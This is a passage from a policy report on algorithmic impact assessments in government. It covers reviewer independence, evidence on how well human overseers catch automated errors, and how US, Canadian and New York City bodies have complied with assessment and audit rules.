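One question for reviewers is whether the purpose is legitimate and justifies the method. In 2020, a court in The Hague accepted the aim of SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from many agencies to find possible benefit fraud. But it stopped the system because the law behind it did not fairly balance that aim against people's privacy, and because the system was too opaque to check. A reviewer of the fraud model therefore has to ask why the benefits office needs to stop payments before an investigator has found anything. Technical reviewers may think this is somebody else's job. The data scientists who reviewed the work permit tool noted that it had been thoroughly vetted from a legal and ethical perspective,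 and did not pursue the question further.

Reviewers also have to decide whether the evidence supports the claims, because an assessment may draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate test report. If the office writes that its model "shows no significant bias", the reviewer has to find the test, notice that it included only 100 tenants with irregular incomes, and point out that the true gap could be 12 points.

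The hardest decision is how to weigh a risk to some people against a benefit to others. Suppose the software company offers two versions of its model. Version B ignores the number of employers an applicant has had, which makes it slightly worse at finding fraud but much less likely to flag honest tenants with irregular incomes. Those tenants have fewer savings, so 12% of them fall into arrears because of the wait, compared with 3% of honest tenants on regular wages.

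| Result per year | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications found | 600 | 550 |
| Honest tenants on regular wages who wait | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| Honest tenants with irregular incomes who wait | 300 | 150 |
| Households that fall into arrears because of the wait | 33 + 36 = 69 | 39 + 18 = 57 |

Version B leaves 12 fewer households in arrears, but it lets through 50 more fraudulent applications and makes 200 more wage earners wait for money they are owed. A larger test would make these numbers more precise, but it could not show which version is better. Assigning each outcome a value in a spreadsheet could easily hide this choice, because setting the values requires the same judgement. The official should make the choice openly, and should also ask whether the office could avoid it by paying rent during investigations.

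Somebody also has to be accountable for the result. The US memorandum requires a signature, which is a good start. Without one, everyone involved can assume that someone else is responsible. For example, an official might launch a system because the expert had no concerns, when the expert had only read documents that the office wrote with information from the supplier. The reviewers of the Canadian work permit tool were right to ask which team would be responsible for auditing it.

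### Time, access and independence

A proper review of the fraud model would take a little over seven working days: about ten hours to check the 60 statements of fact in the assessment, three days to rerun the main tests, a day to talk to investigators and the supplier, and two days to write the report. At €1,000 a day, the office would pay about €7,000, a fifth of what Amsterdam paid Deloitte. The one to three months in the Canadian guide are ample, as long as the office doesn't use them up on contracts, security clearance and translation.

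A colleague with only one free afternoon can check 24 of the 60 statements in four hours if she does nothing else. If six of the 60 are false and she picks at random, she has a 96% chance of finding at least one, so she would probably learn that the file is unreliable. If only one is false, her chance of finding it is 40%, and that one might be the promise that investigators will finish in 15 days. She should therefore start with the statements the decision depends on.

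Limited access is a more serious problem, because extra time does not solve it. The work permit tool's reviewers relied on documents, and the border app's reviewers could not look inside Amazon's software. An official can refuse to approve a system until a reviewer has tested it. The office should settle the reviewer's access before signing the contract, when it has the most influence over the supplier.

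Independence is the weakest part of the arrangements described here. A Canadian department chooses the reviewer, may pay for the review, writes the background section and can write the published summary. *Fair process* found that the immigration department's published reviews were short summaries written by the department itself. An American reviewer may have the same boss as the project team. A consultant who hopes for more work also has a reason to play down problems. None of this means that reviewers are dishonest, and the Canadian ones did make useful criticisms.

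There are reasons to keep reviewers fairly close to the department. Staff may speak more freely to someone they know, and an outsider who has never worked in a benefits office can waste weeks on problems that don't matter. Under the Canadian guide, departments can already compromise by asking the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to arrange a review by an advisory board. A central body could choose reviewers for every system that can cut off someone's income, and pay them from a common fund.

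The office could also make reviewers harder to ignore while still letting the official decide. The reviewer would write the public summary, and an official who wanted to launch with a major issue still open would have to sign a published statement naming the issue and giving the reasons for going ahead.

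## Human oversight promised in the assessment

An official who approves the fraud model despite its wrong flags will probably point out that an investigator looks at every flagged case before the office refuses anyone. Human oversight means that people supervise a system in use and can correct, override or stop it. Assessments often list it as a mitigation measure, but before launch it is a prediction that staff will notice wrong flags and correct them in time. That prediction needs evidence as much as the one about rent arrears does.

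In the benefits office, the investigator's review comes too late to be an effective safeguard. The office stops the rent money as soon as the model flags an application, and clearing an honest tenant typically takes six weeks. Even an investigator who never makes a mistake can't spare the tenant that wait. Suppose the office adds an earlier check, in which a caseworker spends ten minutes on the flag before any payment stops and can release the money. This safeguard looks much better, but its value depends on what the caseworker notices in ten minutes.

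### What the rules require

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 27(1)(e) requires the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) only to describe how the deployer will carry out oversight in line with the provider's instructions.

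Once the high-risk rules apply, the word "effectively" in Article 14 will give regulators grounds to ask for proof that oversight works. But the office could complete its FRIA with an accurate paragraph about its caseworkers, even if they never release a payment.

The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum requires agencies to provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suitable for high-impact uses. Agencies must also train the staff who operate the system and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe that limits serious harm. The memorandum doesn't define "suitable", so each agency decides how much time and skill the oversight needs.

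Canada ties human oversight to the risk level. For decisions at Levels III and IV, the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive required a person to intervene at specific points and make the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's November 2024 draft of the current version, a person still makes the final decision, and people also review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness and can override them. Even at Levels I and II, people take part in quality assurance and can override the system.

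The text adopted in June 2025 differs from that draft. On its May 2026 page, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat cites the duty to consult lawyers under a different number, so officials changed at least the numbering. It also confirms that the required human involvement still increases with the level. The adopted text therefore very probably keeps the rule on final decisions, but a department should take the exact wording from the directive itself.

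Departments can also earn mitigation points for oversight. In the Government of Canada's 2025 questionnaire, they state whether they log overrides and whether they have done training on automation bias. Both are yes-or-no questions. No question covers how long staff have for each case or what share of the system's errors they catch. (The Secretariat's May 2026 page also raises the maximum mitigation score from 75 to 77, so the 15% reduction now takes 62 points instead of 60.)

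### Oversight in name only

Organisations have a legal reason to say that a person is involved in their decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect people, and a decision with real human involvement falls outside it. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) cites EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement.

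According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now permits most solely automated decisions by default. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the people affected and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", a term that ministers can define further. Critics fear that this encourages token involvement, because an organisation might avoid all these safeguards by having an employee hurriedly review each decision.

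When the British data protection regulator, the ICO, looked at automated recruitment tools, most employers thought the tools only supported their decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were in practice making solely automated decisions. A statement in an assessment that "staff make the final decision" may therefore be wrong even if everyone who signed it believes it.

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining the human reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A caseworker in a benefits office might have full authority to release a payment but lack the capacity to review the case because forty other flagged cases are waiting.

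The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a person is not enough by itself. An EDPS checklist (2026) recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk is high, and accepts lighter arrangements where it is lower. That is reasonable, since the planted-error test described below would be excessive for software that sorts office post.

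### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that better wording would solve the problem. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which nobody had properly examined. The research he reviews suggests that people mostly can't. They follow wrong advice, override good advice, and struggle to tell how accurate the algorithm or their own judgement is.

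Green then argues that these policies can do harm. If a legislature worries about an unreliable algorithm, an agency can promise that a person will check it. That promise makes the algorithm acceptable but doesn't improve it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who failed to notice. In the benefits office, that employee would be a caseworker who has ten minutes per flag and didn't choose the model or the workload.

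Under his alternative, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works before launch. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. An impact assessment is an obvious place for the evidence about oversight, but none of the templates discussed so far requires it.

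The argument depends on how badly people review the model's flags. If caseworkers catch most of the wrong ones, their review is a good reason to accept a model that would be unacceptable without it.

### Do people catch the errors?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

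| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The radiologists were reading test images without a patient waiting, and might have been more careful in a clinic. On the other hand, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and users would have less reason to be suspicious of a system that errs less often.

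*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,403 students and human resources staff assessed job applicants with AI advice. Participants did worse when the advice was wrong because they failed to dismiss it. Showing people why the AI reached its answer is a common remedy, but the heatmaps and charts used in these experiments made little difference.

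People did better at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Because of a technical fault, some of the scores they saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the staff had done. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information of their own, including what the caller had told them. This evidence is especially valuable because it comes from real decisions about families.

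Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experimental studies in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

This suggests the office should find out how well its caseworkers judge flagged applications without the score. They have a fair chance of improving on the model, because about 1,400 of its 2,000 flags a year are wrong and a caseworker can phone the tenant to ask about a missing payslip. They could also add their own errors, as Amsterdam's caseworkers did with women and Dutch nationals.

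A good result at launch may not last either. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the drop. Still, an office that relies on its caseworkers' judgement should occasionally check that it hasn't declined.

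### A template from Dagstuhl

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for planning oversight in more detail. The framework came out of a week-long seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers in 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The paper defines oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of an AI system, and judges its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. By that standard, a caseworker who opens every file but releases nobody does not provide effective oversight.

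The template covers the work done with the AI, the people and technology that oversee it, and the process of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. The benefits office might fill in its main entries like this:

| Topic | What the template covers | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Overseers' skills and duties, and how they coordinate | Trained caseworkers check flags; an analyst checks error rates every month |
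| Information | Signals that overseers receive and how they interpret them | The application, bank records and the main reasons for the score |
| Authority | Power to make decisions, such as halting the system | A caseworker can release a payment; the analyst can suspend the model |
| Time | Frequency of monitoring, limits on resources | Every flag before payment stops, ten minutes each |

The analyst is there because Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people correct individual outputs. In the systemic layer, they look for patterns across many cases and have the system changed. In the compliance layer, they enforce laws and contracts. If the office records the right data, the analyst could discover that the model wrongly flags tenants with irregular incomes more often than wage earners, which a caseworker who sees one file at a time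 could never do.

The framework also helps identify why oversight might fail. A caseworker must have access to the relevant facts, notice them and interpret them correctly. If the screen shows only a score, she can't know that a tenant's four employers affected it. If it lists thirty factors, she may miss that one. Or she may notice it and mistake it for a sign of fraud, repeating the model's error. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a practical way of doing so. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. For example, a manager who praises whoever clears the most flags could soon undo the training.

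The researchers tested the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Completing the template well required people who knew the daily work, the technology and the governance rules. The researchers ran the trials themselves, and they tested whether the template was feasible and helped people think, but did not measure whether anyone then caught more errors. The template also has no separate entry for minutes of checking per case, so an office could complete it and still promise more checking than its staff can do.

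### How many people does the promise require?

The benefits office flags 2,000 applications a year, or about eight per working day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 80 minutes a day, which one caseworker can fit in alongside other work.

A national agency with the same procedure might flag 400 cases a day:

400 × 10 minutes = 4,000 minutes ≈ 67 hours

With a working day of seven and a half hours, the agency needs about nine full-time reviewers who do nothing else. If each works 220 of the agency's 250 days a year, because of holidays, illness and training, it needs just over ten posts. If it budgets for only five reviewers, they have under six minutes per case even if all of them work every day, although the statement "a trained member of staff reviews every flag" would still be true.

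Reviewing fewer cases is another way to close the gap. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, discuss AI agents that act too often for the responsible official to attend to each act. They propose turning the official's judgement into rules that software applies in advance, so that only matters the rules cannot settle reach a person. The national agency could keep paying when a late document is the only reason for a flag, and send the other flags to reviewers. Somebody would have to test that rule too, but that is easier than supervising 400 rushed judgements a day.

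### Measuring the share of errors caught

The office can test its caseworkers before launch, much as Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists. It selects 100 old applications that investigators cleared and 100 in which they proved fraud, removes the outcomes, and presents all 200 as new flags. The caseworkers get ten minutes for each, as they will after launch. The test takes about 33 hours of their time.

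If the reviewers release 60 of the honest applications and 20 of the fraudulent ones, they catch 60% of the wrong flags, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. If these rates held in use, about 840 of the 1,400 wrongly flagged tenants would get their money on time each year and 560 would still wait. The office would also pay out on 120 of the 600 fraudulent applications before anyone investigated them.

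The test must include fraudulent applications to show whether caseworkers can tell them from wrongly flagged ones. Caseworkers who released 60 applications from each group would also catch 60% of the wrong flags, but the office could get the same result by releasing payments at random. The office should also repeat the test with five minutes per case, or without the model's score, to learn whether time or the score affects the result.

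Old cases are an imperfect substitute for new ones because the applicants are not typical, as in the tests of the model, and staff may remember some of the files. People also try harder when they know they are being tested. The office should therefore keep hiding known cases among the real ones after launch. Staff should know about the practice but not which cases are planted, and no planted case should stop a real tenant's money. A national agency that adds 20 planted cases a day would have 100 results within a week. The local office would need most of a year if it added one every other day, so its test before launch matters more.

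The override log that the Canadian draft requires is a useful supplement. A low override rate could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is paying attention, but the office can compare the overrides with its rough estimate of how many flags are wrong. If caseworkers release only 100 of the 2,000 flagged applications, they have caught at most 100 of the 1,400 errors, or about 7%.

### When oversight should count

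Before an official accepts oversight as a mitigation measure for a system that can cut off someone's income, the assessment should contain:

- the point at which a person checks the output, and whether that comes before the harm
- what the person can see, including relevant facts that the model does not have
- which outputs the person can change alone, and what happens to staff who do so often
- the expected number of cases, the minutes for each and the posts in the budget
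- the measured share of wrong outputs that staff correct, and of right outputs that they wrongly change
- the result at which the office will suspend the system, and the name of the person who decides.

The office is using its caseworkers' skill as a reason to approve a model that is wrong in 70% of the cases it flags, so it should know how skilled they are. It could reasonably object that this is a lot to demand of caseworkers when nobody tests officials who work without AI in this way, but Amsterdam's experience suggests that testing those officials would be worthwhile too.

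Until it has a test result, the office should calculate the harm as if nobody checked the flags. The office estimates that up to 5% of wrongly flagged tenants fall into arrears because of the wait, so the official would have to approve the model knowing that it could put up to 70 households a year into arrears. With the test result above, the office could lower that figure to 28.

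## What the public record shows about compliance and effect

The benefits office can promise tests, reviews and human oversight in its assessment. The best recent evidence on whether organisations keep such promises comes from the United States, where federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to every high-impact system or stop using it. Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with fields on testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for the high-impact ones, so anyone can compare what an agency reported before and after the deadline.

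The inventories that agencies published in early 2026 had large gaps. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies, 445 of them high-impact. For more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation, the inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An agency may have tested a system and left the field blank, so a gap doesn't prove that safeguards were missing. But agencies had known about the deadline since April 2025, and the previous administration had introduced similar requirements a year before that.

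### The US deadline of 3 April 2026

Reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs matters most because it had reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses (GovExec, 2026). It filled in all nine compliance fields for the 90 uses it had in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also moved four others back to the pre-deployment stage or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied to them.

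The department therefore withdrew about 4% of its deployed high-impact uses. The change of status does not show whether those four tools had failed a test, lacked a document or had hardly any users. The other 90 have complete entries, which is an improvement, but an entry shows only that an assessment exists and at most summarises it, so a reader can't judge from it whether the assessment was any good.

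Smaller users of high-impact AI gave FedScoop or their own inventories a mixture of answers:

| Agency | What it did | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or discontinued every use that fell short | Which uses these were |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short, leaving one high-impact use | Independent review not completed, monitoring plan unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot | No information on appeals for the other two |
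| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use had not met all requirements |
| Energy | Relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact | No comment on the reasons |

NASA's spokesperson said the proper guardrails were in place for its one high-impact use, but the agency's inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The two Copilot tools may well have been mislabelled originally, since staff use such assistants mostly for ordinary office work. Relabelling is not always an evasion, but it has the same effect on an agency's duties whether or not the new label is correct.

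Few agencies used waivers. FedScoop describes only one, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Department of Energy waived the tool's independent review even though it had classified the tool as not high-impact, which meant the review wasn't required. The small number of waivers is weak evidence that agencies met the requirements, because an agency has to report a waiver to OMB with reasons, whereas reclassifying a tool as not high-impact removes all the requirements at once.

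The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither posted an updated inventory nor answered the reporters. A partial government shutdown had left Homeland Security with limited staff for more than 50 days, which may explain part of its delay, but the department had had a year to prepare.

### Late updates and new labels

When Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, it had filled in most of the missing information on more than 50 high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It had also changed several labels. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no reason and deleted its earlier description of the safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for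 Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called this perhaps the most troubling entry, because the agency had done the work and then removed the evidence.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had operated a licence-plate-reading tool since September 2025 but moved it back to the pilot stage, which can exempt it from the minimum practices. ICE may have cut back its use of the tool, but it gave no explanation and deleted every safeguard field, all of which had read "in progress". The department upgraded only one use to high-impact, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration. That tool went live in June, two months after the deadline, and its entry lists the appeal process as not applicable.

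ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One, the Hurricane Score, had rated people in immigration proceedings since 2019 on how likely they were to disappear, on a scale of one to five. The other screened job applicants' CVs and had been in use only since January. These are among the clearest cases of an agency retiring high-impact systems after the deadline, but ICE did not publicly link either decision to an assessment. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at Brookings, guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped the agency much.

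Opinions of the Department of Homeland Security's openness differ widely. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found the required information in the department's January inventory. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the department and ICE failed to meet even minimal standards. They differ partly because the GAO reviewed the required fields, and an inventory can have all of them and still contain little about how well an enforcement tool performs. The GAO also reported in February, before the department deleted some of its entries.

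FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that the Department of Justice had still not posted an update in August. In January, the FBI had not completed any of the requirements for its nine deployed high-impact uses. MeriTalk reported that other parts of the department were in a similar position. The FBI's chief AI officer then told a conference that the bureau had 139 approved uses, compared with 50 in its public inventory, and that some would count as high-impact. The unlisted uses are due to appear in the next annual inventory, so the public could learn of a system up to a year after it starts.

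Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses from across the government that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that had counted as affecting rights or safety under the old rules, 175 were high-impact under the new ones and 32 were not, including nine that the Department of Justice used for law enforcement. For more than half of those 32, the agency said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Only eight uses that had not counted as affecting rights or safety became high-impact.

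FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies have also put 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test is clearer and would cover the fraud model in the benefits office. It would also bring many more systems under the rules, so agencies that already missed the deadline would have more assessments to write.

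### What inspectors found

Each large US agency has an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can interview staff and demand documents. Two inspector general reports from September 2026 show how much the inventories can miss.

The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. Its inspector general then examined a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which the agency had left out of its inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) links the pilot to a $300,000 contract the agency signed in January with the software company Palantir. Managers told the inspector general that the use was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, with good reason given OMB's presumption about fraud detection.

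This is close to the benefits office's situation. An outsider judging the Small Business Administration's compliance by its inventory would have found no failures, because the inventory listed no high-impact systems. The agency has accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better way of identifying high-impact uses.

The Treasury's inspector general for taxes reviewed how staff at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had documented their checks on data. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that four of five cases had no testing documentation. Managers said the checks had taken place but that documenting or standardising them had not been a priority. They may be right, but a reviewer who has to approve a system can't rely on an undocumented test. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*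 (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks in some cases. The agency planned to complete impact assessments of its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

Inspectors are especially important where the public can see little. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. The IRS had left 65 of them out of public reporting because they were too sensitive or were exempt as research and development.

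Compliance was uneven before this administration. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study that found nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish a required inventory. Langevin argues that if each agency designs its own procedures, the results will depend more on its staff and budget than on the risks of its systems. The new rules worsen this in one respect by giving agencies more freedom to choose who does the independent review. But the number of systems alone does not explain who fell behind, since the department with by far the most high-impact uses filled in every field on time, while NASA could not finish the review of a single system.

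### Canada: 409 systems and no compliance rate

Canada has required assessments for longer, but its public record is harder to interpret. In November 2025, the federal government published its first AI register. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, which came from 42 institutions. About 86% were tools for government employees, such as chatbots that summarise documents, and only 21% used personal information. Of the 409 systems, 44% were still in development and 39% were in production.

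Das and colleagues noticed few completed Algorithmic Impact Assessments (AIAs) among the entries and see a gap between the formal requirement and practice. *Fair process* had counted 26 published AIAs by June 2025, but the 6% obtained by dividing that count by 409 is not a meaningful compliance rate.

A translation tool that supports no administrative decision doesn't need an AIA, and departments may not need one yet for the roughly 180 systems in development. Systems from before April 2020 may also be exempt. The directive also covers simple automated rules that many people wouldn't call AI, like those in the work permit tool, so some of the 26 assessments may be for systems that aren't in the register.

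The correct calculation is:

compliance rate = systems in use that need an AIA and have published one / all systems in use that need an AIA

Neither number is public. About 160 of the registered systems are in production. Suppose 20 of the 26 AIAs belong to systems in this group. If only 40 of the 160 need an AIA, the compliance rate is 50%. If 130 need one, it is 15%. The same problem affects a figure Das and colleagues cite from another register, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment. Such a low share is a good reason to ask questions, but calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many of the 303 tools needed an assessment.

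The register also has gaps. Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications, does not appear in it under that name. Some entries leave out what matters most to the people affected. The border agency's Fuzzy Search uses 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods, but its entry contains almost nothing on how officers review the flags, so a traveller cannot tell whether a flag leads to a quick look at a passport or an hour of questioning.

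Two extra columns would solve the counting problem. One would record whether the directive applies to the system, with a reason if it does not, and the other would link to the AIA. Departments must already determine whether the directive applies before they decide whether to fill in the form.

### New York's bias audits

New York City has a narrower rule for private companies as well as other employers. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity:

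impact ratio = share of a group that the tool selects / share of the most-selected group that it selects

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 can keep using the tool under that law, although candidates may still sue under other laws.

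Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may believe its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell these cases apart.

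Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat these groups similarly. But an employer that gets a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, so the published audits probably overrepresent good results.

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department waited for complaints and received only two in two years, which is unsurprising because candidates seldom know why they were rejected. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools never reached the department. City officials had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. A regulator can therefore miss most problems even when it looks for them, so a low count is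 weak evidence of compliance.

The federal government treats similar tools more leniently when it is the employer. In August 2026, its personnel office advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

### Do assessments change decisions?

An organisation complies by publishing a form on time, but the assessment is meant to prevent harm. After an assessment, an organisation may stop a system, alter it, relabel it or go ahead as planned. Public records contain examples of each outcome, and nearly all of these examples can be explained in more than one way.

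| Outcome | Example | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | ICE retired its Hurricane Score | The score may not have been useful |
| Altered | Canada's immigration department added twice-weekly checks to its work permit tool after peer review | The department may have planned similar checks anyway |
| Relabelled | Energy changed the category of two Copilot tools | The first label may have been too cautious |
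| No recorded change | The FBI had nine high-impact uses in operation with none of the requirements complete | Safeguards may exist that nobody had finished documenting |

The work permit tool is the most convincing of these examples because the reviewers made a specific recommendation and the department responded with a specific change. But nobody has shown that the checks caught errors that would otherwise have harmed applicants. In the two best-documented cases of a city changing its plans, the questionnaire was not the main cause. Amsterdam stopped its welfare model after a live pilot, and San José's assessors gave a newspaper most of the credit.

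The relabelled systems are the easiest to misread. Suppose an agency has ten deployed high-impact systems and six meet the requirements, a compliance rate of 60%. If it relabels the other four as not high-impact, the rate rises to 100% without any change to the systems themselves. Anyone who reports such a rate should also report how many systems left the high-impact category, and why.

Even if every agency filled in every field, published records could not show which harms were prevented, partly because abandoned projects leave few traces. If a Canadian team drops its plan because of its first AIA, the public may find no record of it. Improvements can also be missing from the public record, because departments have to publish only the second of their two AIAs. If a team removed a harmful feature between the two, the published form describes the system without that feature.

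There is also no record of what would have happened without the assessment. Suppose the assessment persuades the benefits office to add its caseworker check, which cuts the number of households in arrears from 70 a year to 28. The office can count the 28, but the other 42 households pay their rent and never learn that they were at risk. Supporters of the assessment therefore can't identify the families it helped, although critics can identify those who were harmed despite it.

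Publishing both versions of the AIA would at least show what changed between design and launch. A regulator would need a comparison to learn whether the assessment caused those changes. A European authority that receives 500 fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) a year could randomly select 50 for a full examination before launch and another 50 to go without one. If offices changed 30% of the examined systems and 10% of the others, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 35, which would be good evidence that examination leads to changes. The authority would still have to follow up with the people affected to learn whether the changes helped them, and the comparison would leave some worrying systems unexamined.

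### Paperwork, or a slow way of learning

Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, made a case for assessments in 2021 that does not depend on every organisation taking them seriously. He says their aims are to make organisations think about harm early enough to change a system, and to make them document their decisions so that others can hold them to account and write better rules later.

Selbst expected the first aim to be difficult in the short term. Only the company that builds a system knows enough to assess it, so regulators depend on its cooperation, but the company wants to make money and avoid lawsuits. He argued that the second aim needs only partial compliance, because policymakers can learn even from incomplete records what kinds of systems exist and which questions people cannot answer. Over time, engineers and managers could also come to see assessments as part of good work,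 which would reduce the need for enforcement.

Critics counter that the documents become an end in themselves. Das and colleagues warn that registers like Canada's may turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise". On this view, a bad assessment can be worse than none, because an official can point to it when somebody asks whether the system is safe. The data scientists in Nahar and colleagues' study who completed their templates only to satisfy clients are a fair example of this problem.

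The record since 2021 gives some support to Selbst's argument about policy learning. Canadian officials used their experience with early AIAs to add questions about bias and the reasons for automation. In the United States, Brookings was able to show, even from incomplete inventories, that the phrase "principal basis" was behind most of the downgrades it traced, which would help anyone rewriting the definition. There are also signs that these practices are becoming routine. The number of agencies contributing to the US inventory rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, and many of the minimum practices survived a change of administration that reversed much else.

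Partial records are useful only if they don't systematically leave out unfavorable information. If employers publish only good audits, policymakers will see only evidence that hiring tools are fair. They will learn little about border technology if agencies delete the description of a system's safeguards when they downgrade the system. Friedler told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs explained its protections for veterans in less detail in its 2025 inventory than in 2024, which made her less confident in the care behind them.

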